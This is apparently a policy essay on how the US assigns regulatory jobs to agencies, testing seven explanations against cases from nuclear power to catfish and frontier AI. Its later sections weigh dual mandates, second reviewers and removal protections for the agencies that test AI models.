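Congress moved catfish to the meat inspectors, and the White House put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws. In both cases another agency knew more about the subject, so expertise can't be the whole explanation. The disputes over nuclear power, aviation, drilling, finance, food and AI suggest seven explanations, and each makes a prediction that could fail:

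- Existing law: the job goes to the agency whose statute already comes closest to covering the product. An agency with a weaker legal claim should lose.
- Technical capacity: it goes to the agency with the most people who understand the product.
- Committee jurisdiction: it goes to an agency that the committee writing the bill already supervises. No committee should give a job away to another committee's agency.
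- Type of crisis: it goes to the agency that normally handles the kind of harm that caused the alarm.
- Industry preference: it goes to the agency that the main companies ask for.
- Closeness to the president: it goes where the president and the officials he trusts want it.
- The agency's own wish: it goes to an agency that asked for it, and not to one that was avoiding it.

In the table, "yes" means the outcome matched the prediction. A dash means there is no clear test, for example because the experts moved along with the job or because nobody knows what the agency wanted. The marks are judgments, and some are debatable. The table omits Britain and the European Union because the predictions concern congressional committees and the American president.

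| Job and who got it | Law | Experts | Committees | Crisis | Industry | President | Own wish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial reactors: AEC, 1954 | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Reactor safety: NRC, 1974 | no | – | yes | mixed | yes | yes | – |
| Crash investigation: independent NTSB, 1974 | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Air safety: stays with the FAA, 1996 | yes | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – |
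| Offshore rigs: MMS, 1982 | – | – | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Offshore rigs: separate safety bureau, 2011 | – | – | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| Offshore rigs: merged agency, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Futures: CFTC, 1974 | mixed | mixed | yes | yes | yes | – | no |
| Swaps: SEC and CFTC, 2010 | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Crypto exchanges: still undecided | mixed | – | mixed | no | no | no | no |
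| Most foods: FDA leaves USDA, 1940 | – | – | mixed | – | – | yes | – |
| Engineered crops: three agencies, 1986 | yes | yes | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Egg barns: FDA, 1999 | mixed | no | – | – | – | – | yes |
| Catfish: USDA, 2008 | no | no | yes | – | yes | no | – |
| Cultured meat: FDA and USDA, 2019 | yes | yes | – | – | mixed | – | – |
| AI incident reports: state offices, 2025–26 | – | mixed | – | – | – | – | – |
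| Designating dangerous models: NSA, 2026 | – | mixed | – | yes | no | yes | – |
| Software-flaw clearinghouse: Treasury, 2026 | no | no | – | mixed | – | yes | mixed |
| Blocking Anthropic's models: Commerce, 2026 | yes | mixed | – | mixed | – | yes | – |
| Total yes / no / mixed | 7 / 3 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 0 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 1 | 11 / 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 / 1 |

Closeness to the president fits the outcome in eleven cases, more than any other explanation. In eight of them, however, the match is almost automatic because the president or one of his officials made the decision. Where Congress decided, this explanation fits three cases and fails in two. Committee jurisdiction has no clear misses, but only seven cases test it, and a committee that writes a bill tends to favor the agencies it oversees.

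The best explanation depends on who is deciding. When Congress decides, committee jurisdictions are the best guide. When a president decides alone, what has alarmed him and whom he trusts are better guides. Older laws mostly determine which agency can act quickly, as Commerce did in June 2026.

### The worst misfits

The 2008 farm bill moved catfish inspection from the FDA to the Department of Agriculture, although the FDA had both the legal authority and the expertise. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that law and expertise decide which agency gets the authority. The catfish farmers' wishes and the agriculture committees' control of the bill explain the result much better. The president didn't decide it either, since Congress passed the bill over George W. Bush's veto, although he objected mainly to its farm subsidies.

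Congress still hasn't given any agency authority over the main crypto exchanges, even though the CFTC wanted it, most of the industry wanted the CFTC to have it, Trump supported the bill, and the collapse of FTX had supplied a crisis. Most of these explanations predict which agency will win but assume that one will. That assumption can fail because opponents who agree on little else can still block a bill together in the Senate.

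The Treasury probably got the clearinghouse partly because Trump trusted its secretary, Scott Bessent, at a time when CISA was short of staff and leaders. The fear that hackers would attack banks helps explain why the Treasury was a candidate at all, but not why it should coordinate repairs for water systems.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a different kind of exception. The Atomic Energy Commission already had the legal authority, the staff and a friendly congressional committee, but it still lost its safety work to the NRC, because an existing agency keeps its authority only while enough people trust it.

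### King on how committees gain turf

King (1994), in *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions*, explains how committee lines come about. King, a political scientist, examined 2,534 hearings of the House Commerce Committee from 1947 to 1990. House rules list each committee's subjects, and because the list rarely changes, many scholars had assumed that committees' turf was nearly fixed. King found that it grew steadily. When a bill fell between two committees, nonpartisan clerks called parliamentarians sent it to the one whose existing work seemed closest, and this set a precedent for later bills on the subject. (Formally the Speaker does this, but Speakers have rarely been involved since 1910.)

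The Commerce Committee gained 133 issues this way, 110 of them in connection with a bill on something it already controlled. It got into health policy through shipping, as bills on trade led to bills on quarantine at ports, then on hospitals for sailors, and by 1900 on public health in general. The House later revised its written rules, mostly to record the issues the committee had already taken over.

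King deliberately chose the committee with the strongest reputation for expanding, so other committees probably gain less. He also studied committees rather than agencies, but a committee that wins a subject has good reason to give the work to an agency it supervises. Securities were on the Commerce Committee's written list of subjects from 1946 until 2001, when they moved to the financial services committee. Futures stayed with the agriculture committee throughout, and the SEC and the CFTC still divide their work along roughly the same line.

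If AI follows this pattern, the first few referrals could matter for decades. The House science committee already has a claim to jurisdiction through NIST, whose forerunner, the Bureau of Standards, was listed under the Commerce Committee's jurisdiction in 1946.

*Common Ground* (Baughman 2006) argues that House committees with overlapping jurisdictions often bargain successfully, even on prominent issues. The finance and agriculture committees did so on the Dodd–Frank Act, when they agreed to divide authority over swaps and let the bill pass.

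In November 2026, Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In a letter his office published, John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee on AI to "complement" the existing committees (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Select committees often can't send bills to the floor. If this one couldn't, it would draw attention to AI but leave authority over AI bills with the existing committees.

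### Carpenter on reputation

In *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Carpenter traces the FDA's control over which drugs Americans can buy mainly to its reputation for competence and vigilance. Carpenter also found that this reputation constrained the agency, which had to keep looking careful. From 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, which was causing severe birth defects in Europe. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs work, which FDA reviewers had already been asking about for years.

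Reputation helps explain why the AEC lost its safety work. The hearings on emergency cooling had damaged its credibility, and by 1974 almost nobody in Congress would defend leaving that work with the agency. Reputation also helps explain CAISI's position, since an agency's reputation can differ between audiences. CAISI has a good reputation among people who test models, but this seems to have counted for little in the White House.

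One limit of the argument is that *Reputation and Power* is about a single, unusually powerful agency. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises the book's history but finds it less helpful on what motivates regulators. The FDA also lost its authority over catfish despite its reputation. Reputation may matter most when the public is paying attention, as it was with thalidomide and nuclear reactors.

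### Moe on agencies built by compromise

In a 1989 essay, the political scientist Terry Moe asked why so many agencies seem badly designed, and examined the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Environmental Protection Agency. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, he concluded that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective". The groups that win a new agency worry that their opponents will control it after the next election, so they restrict it with detailed rules. The losing groups have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for appeals, delays and divided powers. Presidents then add controls of their own.

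For example, when Congress was debating the law that created OSHA, unions wanted the Labor Department to run workplace safety, but business groups opposed this. Under the 1970 law, the Labor Department writes the rules and inspects workplaces, but Congress put the research in the health department and sent appeals to a separate commission.

Several AI proposals limit the oversight they create. California's legislators dropped independent audits and most of the original penalty to pass SB 53. H.R. 9363 would establish CAISI in law but deny it any power to regulate. Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to win in court before blocking a model.

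Moe's theory is better at explaining how Congress designs an agency than which agency it chooses. The theory is also hard to disprove, because almost any awkward clause in a law could be a concession to someone. The 1974 law that separated the NTSB from the Transportation Department is a partial counterexample, since it had fairly few awkward clauses and has lasted.

Moe's theory has more trouble explaining the newest AI bills. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), by December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They are a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican. Moe would expect Democrats to keep this power away from a president they distrust, but they would put it in a department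 whose secretary Trump can dismiss. CAISI's staff and committee jurisdictions probably explain this choice better than Moe's theory does. The sponsors may also expect another president to be in office for most of the time the law is in force.

### Loper Bright and the stretching of old laws

An agency can still read an old law broadly, but this has been harder to defend in court since June 28, 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision ended the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority.

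According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era*, the ruling that overturned Chevron rests mainly on the idea that every statute has a single best meaning. An agency's reasonable reading of a statute now loses if a court finds a better one. But the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) notes that Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency, and that courts must respect that choice if the Constitution allows it.

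The CFTC, for example, plans to use a provision of the Dodd–Frank Act to claim some authority over direct purchases of crypto. A judge would first ask what the provision most likely means, and then whether Congress left any part of that question to the agency. Judges can still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently for a long time, but the CFTC's earlier statements to Congress conflict with its current view.

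The Commerce Department has a similar problem, because its order against Anthropic contradicted its earlier advice on the remote use of software. Under Chevron, it could have argued that its new reading was at least reasonable.

However, *Loper Bright* may protect companies less against export-control orders than against other agency actions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the ruling rests on a section of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. The export-control act exempts most of the department's actions under it from that section. A company would have to make the harder argument that the order violated the Constitution or clearly went beyond the statute, or else disobey the order and challenge it if prosecuted.

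Courts are also slow, and Anthropic had its models back before any judge had ruled. Loper Bright is therefore a bigger obstacle to a permanent system built on an old law than to an emergency order. A system like the 1986 one for engineered food would be riskier to set up today, because the FDA would have to persuade judges that "new animal drug" is the best description of a salmon's added DNA.

### Why these cases can't give probabilities

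The table includes these nineteen cases because they are well known, and disputes usually become well known when something goes wrong or powerful people disagree. Agencies start regulating many new products without any dispute. Existing law probably decides most of those cases, so it is likely more important than the table suggests.

The cases also overlap. Three come from the same administration within a few weeks in 2026, and several involve the same agriculture committees. The pattern that committees matter when Congress decides was drawn from these cases, so they can't independently confirm it. The outcome matched the president's choice in eleven of the thirteen cases, but that doesn't mean the president's choice has an 85 percent chance of winning the next dispute. The forecasts below are therefore conditional and don't include numbers.

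### If Congress passes a Commerce-based law

Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Hickenlooper expected them to hold at most 56 Senate seats. To pass a law, they would still need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate commerce committee, also wants NIST to set the standards, with testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She could become the committee's chair.

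If a law like this passes, Commerce will probably take over the routine work, while the NSA keeps its classified cyber tests and the White House keeps control of emergencies. An aide to Cantwell's committee told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, so even supporters of a civilian system expect to divide the testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, as Hashim and colleagues point out, but the Commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. The secretary is unlikely to use them against the president's wishes, because the president can fire the secretary.

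King's research also suggests that Commerce would get later AI jobs as well as the first. Any of these events within two years of the law's passage would count against this forecast: the NSA hands its designations to Commerce, a secretary openly defies the president over a release, or Congress gives the next major AI job to another department.

### If Congress passes nothing

Unless Congress assigns authority over frontier AI by law, it will depend on whom Trump trusts, and it will probably move again. The White House reassigned oversight duties several times in 2026 without a vote in Congress, and each change made the next one easier because no statute protected the previous arrangement.

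The companies would also do more of the checking themselves. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

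Jay Clayton may go further and let the industry create its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows this approach from his time at the SEC, which supervises a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers. In an emergency, Commerce could still use the export law.

This forecast is wrong if the same offices still have the same jobs at the end of 2027. A court ruling that remote use of a model is not an export would also undermine the part about Commerce.

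### If the next alarming incident is biological

The lead would probably shift toward the Energy Department's laboratories and the government's health and biodefense offices, and the NSA would matter less. The type of crisis matched the outcome in six of ten tests, and the government's biological experts mostly work outside the NSA. According to Horizon, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said in mid-2025 that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could test whether AI helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

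The Treasury's role in 2026 shows that a trusted official can take a job away from the more obvious agency. Clayton already runs a task force with a broad charter, and he could keep the lead and borrow scientists from the laboratories.

This forecast would look wrong if, six months after a serious biological incident, the NSA still decided which models were dangerous and neither the Energy Department nor a health agency had gained a formal role in testing them. The timing of such an incident is uncertain. Dean Ball expects a biological equivalent of Mythos soon, but Horizon notes that many people are skeptical.

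### If the presidency changes hands

A new president will take office by January 2029 and will probably abolish, rename or restaff the White House bodies within a year, but keep the testing staff at the Commerce Department. Biden's testing institute outlasted his AI order under a new name, CAISI. It had employees who were hard to replace and agreements with companies, and a president who wants to know what a model can do needs somebody to test it.

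The new president's party will affect whether the Super Intelligence Force continues. JD Vance is a member and might keep it, while a Democrat would have little reason to. A statute passed before the new president takes office would make the Commerce system harder to undo, though a new commerce secretary could still enforce it very differently.

It would count against the forecast if a president from the other party either kept the Super Intelligence Force for a full year with the same duties and mostly the same leadership, or closed CAISI and moved its testing to another department.

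## How the choice of agency affects safety

An agency with authority over a technology has to divide its limited staff and attention among its goals. The usual argument against dual mandates, which require an agency to both promote and regulate an industry, is that safety loses out in this division even if nobody at the agency is corrupt. Time spent promoting the industry is time not spent on safety, and officials get credit for promotion because people can see its results, such as a new plant or an export deal. Officials get little credit for preventing an accident because nobody sees it, so those who respond to credit will neglect safety.

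### A model of divided effort

The economic theory behind this argument comes largely from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The paper's model supports this worry. If two tasks compete for a worker's attention and one is hard to measure, strongly rewarding the other can do more harm than good, and a fixed salary may be better.

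A much simpler version fits a regulator. Suppose an agency has one unit of effort. It spends a share x on promotion and the rest, 1 − x, on safety, and its leaders choose x to get as much credit as possible:

credit = a√x + b√(1 − x)

The credit for promotion is a, and the credit for safety is b. The square roots mean that the first hours spent on a task achieve more than later ones. At the best split, the leaders can't gain by moving a little effort from one task to the other, so a/√x equals b/√(1 − x). Solving this gives safety a share of b²/(a² + b²).

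If safety and promotion earn equal credit, safety gets half the effort. If safety earns half as much credit as promotion, it gets one-fifth, and if it earns a third as much, it gets one-tenth. The exact figures depend on the square roots, which are a convenient assumption, but the less rewarded task gets less effort with any similar curve.

By the same model, splitting an agency may change less than people hope. A separate safety agency spends all its effort on safety, but Congress sets its budget. If members of Congress also get half as much credit for safety as for promotion, they might give the safety agency one-fifth of the combined budget, and safety would get no more than it did before the split. A split helps if Congress cares more about safety than the old agency's leaders did, or if a separate budget makes it harder to do what the AEC did and move safety money to other programs.

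### Do safety and promotion really compete?

In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Biber (2009) applies this theory to federal agencies. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with goals that are easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency hasn't been captured by an industry and wants exactly what Congress wants, because it can only demonstrate success on the measurable goals.

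But some goals help each other, as safety and promotion usually do in aviation. In the simple model, safety would get about 45 percent of the effort if it earned 90 percent as much credit as promotion. A dual mandate is probably less dangerous when the customers are also the people at risk, because they can take their business elsewhere. People who live near a reactor can't do this so easily, and neither can people who might die from a virus that somebody else designed with the help of an AI model.

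Biber's main example of neglect is the Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Its original job was mostly to protect water supplies and produce timber. In 1960 Congress told it to manage the forests for recreation, grazing and wildlife as well, and in 1976 it added more detailed duties to protect species, soil and scenery. Timber is easy to count, but one researcher estimated in the mid-1980s that tracking a single major bird species in one forest could cost over $1 million a year.

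Logging in the national forests reached record levels in the 1980s, and the service was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which depends on old forests. In a 1990 survey, its employees described it as heavily focused on timber. This fits the theory, but congressional appropriations committees and President Reagan also wanted more timber. Biber acknowledges this pressure and argues that the service's professional culture mattered too. We can't tell from this case how much of the neglect came from measurement problems and how much from politicians who preferred logging.

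The assumption about credit is the weakest part of the argument. Regulators get little credit for preventing accidents but a lot of blame when one happens, which is why supporters of nuclear power think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is too cautious. In the model, b is high when people remember a recent disaster and falls as they forget it. For example, Congress held almost no hearings on the offshore drilling agency's safety work in the years before Deepwater Horizon.

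### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

Carrigan (2018) writes in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* that scholars and practitioners of public administration "uniformly agree" that multiple mandates impede an agency's performance. Much of the evidence had come from individual failures, which are a poor test of the idea because nobody investigates the agencies with several mandates that work well. Carrigan therefore compared 144 federal agencies in his 2012 dissertation.

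He used scores from the White House budget office, which rated about 1,000 government programs between 2002 and 2008. For each agency, he averaged the part of its programs' ratings that measured results, on a scale from 0 to 100, giving larger programs more weight.

| What the agency did | Number of agencies | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
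| Regulation and something else | 38 | 47.9 |

Mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than the others, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.017). The gap was about 9.5 points after controlling for each agency's budget size and political leaning. Political leaning was worth controlling for because the Bush administration's budget office gave noticeably higher scores to agencies with more conservative missions. Comparing agencies within the same department gave nearly the same gap.

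This is fairly good evidence that agencies that mix regulation with other work tend to perform worse. But it doesn't fit the simple model very well. If mixed agencies were neglecting regulation to promote something else, their other programs should have done well, but those programs averaged 48.2, about as poor as the 49.0 average for their regulatory programs.

Confusion may explain mixed agencies' lower scores better than neglect. In government surveys, 29 percent of their employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32 percent elsewhere. Carrigan found that this difference accounted for part of the lower scores, but mixed agencies still did significantly worse after he allowed for it. Agencies that combined grants, loans or research with other work didn't score reliably lower, so having several jobs of any kind wasn't the whole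 problem either.

The comparison also has limits as evidence about dual mandates. Carrigan counted an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory program and one other program, so many of his 38 agencies probably didn't promote the industries they regulated. Only 11 agencies did nothing but regulate. The scores measure whether programs met their stated goals, not how many accidents they prevented. Some mixed agencies also did very well, with the best scoring 86.8, so an agency that combines jobs can clearly still perform well.

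The scores are also old. Krause (2025), in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, estimated the performance of 135 departments and agencies from 2002 to 2024, so researchers could now repeat Carrigan's test on newer data. Even then, comparing agencies wouldn't show what would happen to a particular agency if Congress split it.

### What a combined agency knows

The best argument for giving one agency two jobs is that one job may produce information the other needs. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve, which also sets interest rates. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, defended keeping the two jobs together at a hearing in March 2010. They and other supporters argued that supervising banks gave the Fed data for setting interest rates and helped it judge which banks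 to lend to in an emergency.

Opponents replied that the Fed had failed to stop the investment bank Lehman Brothers from hiding its debts, even though it had officials on site. They also worried that the Fed might set interest rates to protect struggling banks and so hide its mistakes as their supervisor. Congress left supervision with the Fed but created a vice chairman for it, and gave consumer protection, which had less to do with interest rates, to a new bureau with its own presidential appointee. This was a sensible compromise because Congress separated the jobs according to how closely they were connected.

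The simple model shows how much more effective the old agency's safety staff would have to be to cancel out the benefit of a split. Suppose Congress splits an agency that spends one-fifth of its effort on safety and gives the new safety agency half of the total. Safety results would rise from √0.2 (about 0.45) to √0.5 (about 0.71). To match that with one-fifth of the effort, the old agency's safety staff would need to be about 58 percent more effective than the new agency's. That could easily be true in a new field where nearly all the experts work for the agency promoting the technology, as they did for the AEC in the 1950s. It becomes less likely as the industry grows and more people learn how the technology works.

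A combined agency also must weigh trade-offs that a safety-only body can ignore. If a regulator's only goal is to prevent harm from drugs, it can succeed by approving nothing, leaving sick people without new treatments. Congress has therefore told the FDA both to ensure that drugs are safe and to review them promptly. Even a regulator with no duty to promote an industry usually needs some reason to care about delay.

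Splitting an agency doesn't get rid of the trade-off either. Biber points out that it would be silly to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same piece of land. Somebody would have to settle their disputes, and that coordinator would have all the conflicting goals. But a split does make the disagreement more likely to become public. When the AEC's commissioners decided not to publish their accident study, the argument stayed inside the agency.

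Two options between combining and splitting are to let one agency make the decision while another comments on it, or to give the second agency a veto. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service can conclude that another agency's project would endanger a species, and environmental groups can sue to enforce the law. Biber thinks a veto is more effective than a comment but brings more lawsuits and delay.

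### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose two agencies test the same AI models and each misses 20 percent of the dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4 percent of the faults (20 percent of 20 percent). But each agency may be less careful because it knows the other is also checking. If each then misses 45 percent, together they miss about 20 percent, so the government pays for two reviews but gets about as much protection as one careful agency would provide.

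Two agencies that review the same system may make related mistakes. Suppose each agency misses 20 percent of the faults, and half of those are of a kind neither agency knows how to look for. Together they miss about 11 percent of the faults, instead of the 4 percent they would miss if their mistakes were independent. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when it uses different methods or looks for different things, and giving both agencies the same benchmark wastes much of the benefit.

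Letting either of two agencies stop a release also blocks more safe models. If each agency wrongly objects to 10 percent of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they will block 19 percent.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for the same task. In their model, though, the second worker only adds hours of the same labor and can't catch the first one's mistakes, so the result has little bearing on independent reviews. It is more relevant to the danger that both reviewers will relax.

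*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) cites the legal scholar Jacob Gersen for the argument that overlapping agencies can compete productively. It also cites a model by the political scientist Michael Ting, in which duplication can help Congress get the policy it wants when the agencies want something else. Agencies in Ting's model can also leave the work to each other, so a second agency may do more harm than good if the first already wants what Congress wants.

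The filth that went unreported in Iowa's egg barns before the 2010 recall may be an example, since the Agriculture Department could leave responsibility for the barns to the FDA.

Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" because it covers arrangements with very different problems. Their categories also fit frontier AI.

| Arrangement | Their example | A comparable AI arrangement | Main danger |
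| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies do the same job | The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law | CAISI and the NSA both test hacking skills | Each relaxes, or they reach conflicting decisions |
| Agencies do related jobs | The FDA and the Agriculture Department regulate different foods | One agency tests for cyber risks and another for biological risks | Some risks fall between them |
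| Agencies with different missions share a task | Police and land agencies work along the border | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA build one benchmark | Each puts its own mission first |
| Every agency must agree | Several agencies approve a power line across federal land | A law requires two agencies to approve each release | Any one of them can block it |

Freeman and Rossi generally prefer coordinating agencies to merging them, partly because committees of Congress rarely give up their jurisdiction. Agencies can consult each other, sign agreements or write rules jointly, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the highway safety agency did for cars. Consultation may be optional, or an agency may have to respond publicly to the other agency's advice or even get its consent.

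Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director must consult several officials before deciding that a model is dangerous, but doesn't have to answer them publicly or get their agreement. Requiring the director to answer them in writing would be a modest improvement. The answers could be classified, and Congress could still read them later if the NSA missed a dangerous model. This would give the other officials a reason to check the NSA's work carefully without giving them a veto.

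### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

A second reviewer also has to be free to disagree. Congress used to protect members of many commissions by letting the president remove them only for good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

On June 29, 2026, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The majority thought this makes government more democratic, since such officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme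 Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). That is a serious argument, because voters cannot directly remove a commissioner who regulates badly.

The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies all count. An AI commission that could block a model would almost certainly be exercising executive power too.

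The same day, the Court protected a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, from removal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow and emphasizes that the administration hadn't let Cook argue her case before firing her. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Court relied on the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such history, so the Fed's exception probably wouldn't help it.

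A body that only tests models might have a better chance of staying independent of the president. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates has executive power. Under the Court's opinion, Congress may also set up independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could therefore put a testing office in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office, and have it report dangerous models to lawmakers and the public.

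A testing office in the legislative branch would have limited powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The office therefore couldn't stop a release, and it might not be able to fine a company for refusing to hand over a model. It would probably have to rely on companies to share their models voluntarily or on an executive agency to enforce access. Congress may have to choose between giving a tester strong powers and protecting it from the president.

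### Other ways to protect a regulator

Congress can control how an agency makes decisions. It could require a quorum, which is a minimum number of members present, or require more than a bare majority to act. On a commission divided between the parties, requiring more than a bare majority would mean at least one member of the minority party had to agree. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting.

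The effect on safety depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. Suppose the president fires so many members of an AI commission that it lacks a quorum and can't issue licenses or orders. If developers need a license before each release, they can't release new models, but if the commission has to issue an order to stop a release, it can't stop one. A quorum rule therefore protects safety much more under a licensing system, although a president and Congress would be under great pressure to abolish the rule as soon as it stopped an American company.

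The White House also reviews regulations before agencies issue them. Presidents had long exempted independent commissions from this review, but in February 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14215 required them to submit their significant rules too. It also required them to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. Biber treats this review by the White House budget office as one agency regulating another. It can help, because a reviewer who asks about costs may notice that a safety rule is expensive and does little. But if the president is also promoting the industry, the review can create the conflict of a dual mandate in an agency whose statute doesn't give it one.

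An emergency order about a single model isn't normally a regulation, so it might escape this review. But after *Slaughter*, the president could call the head of the agency, who would know that refusing a request could lead to being fired.

Legal protection alone was never enough. *The fatal flaws that stop regulators from succeeding*, published by ANZSOG, a school for public officials in Australia and New Zealand, calls regulators' independence "illusory" in practice because governments control their money and appointments. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had legal protections in 1979 but still overlooked the warnings before Three Mile Island. But a commissioner who can't be fired easily can at least object in public. We should expect fewer public objections now, even from commissions that never get an explicit order from the White House.

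This also weakens the case for overlap. If the president can remove the heads of both reviewing agencies, political pressure can make both miss the same fault. In the earlier example, that shared pressure could matter more than improving either agency's tests.

### Testing at Commerce, the NSA or a separate body

Carrigan's results apply only loosely to CAISI for now, because it tests models but doesn't regulate them. They would become more relevant if Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to block releases, since the department would then both promote American AI companies and regulate them. CAISI's staff might care a lot about safety, but the secretary would get visible credit for exports and very little for preventing a dangerous release.

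Publishing test results would help, because CAISI would get some credit for finding faults and the secretary would find it embarrassing to ignore them. Congress could also forbid CAISI's testers from doing promotional work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports such restrictions when a worker's main job is hard to measure. Neither change would require moving CAISI, and both would be more useful than a general instruction to put safety first. The secretary could still overrule the testers, so Congress would need to require a written explanation when that happens.

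When a tester at an intelligence agency such as the NSA finds a flaw, the agency's spying and defense missions conflict. The agency can use the flaw secretly to gather intelligence that it can show to the president, or report it and perhaps prevent an attack that nobody will hear about. Biber's theory predicts that the agency will report too few flaws, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because the work is classified.

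The NSA could therefore keep testing while someone else decides what to do with the flaws it finds. The White House-led disclosure process already does part of this. An independent reviewer would also be especially valuable here, and CAISI could fill that role by retesting some of the same models with its own methods, without seeing the NSA's results first. The government would learn much less from the second test if CAISI used the NSA's benchmark and knew the results in advance.

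A separate body would have the clearest goal, but it would still need some reason to care about the benefits of the models it might block. Even with better incentives, it might do worse than CAISI or the NSA for the first year or two while it recruited staff.

After *Slaughter*, the testing body best protected from the president would probably be a small office that works for Congress, has no power to block anything and publishes what it can. CAISI and the NSA could continue their own tests, and Commerce could keep the power to stop a release. The president could ignore the office's warnings but couldn't fire the people who gave them. This would only work if the office could get access to the models, and OpenAI or Anthropic might reasonably ask why they should give an unreleased product to another government tester.
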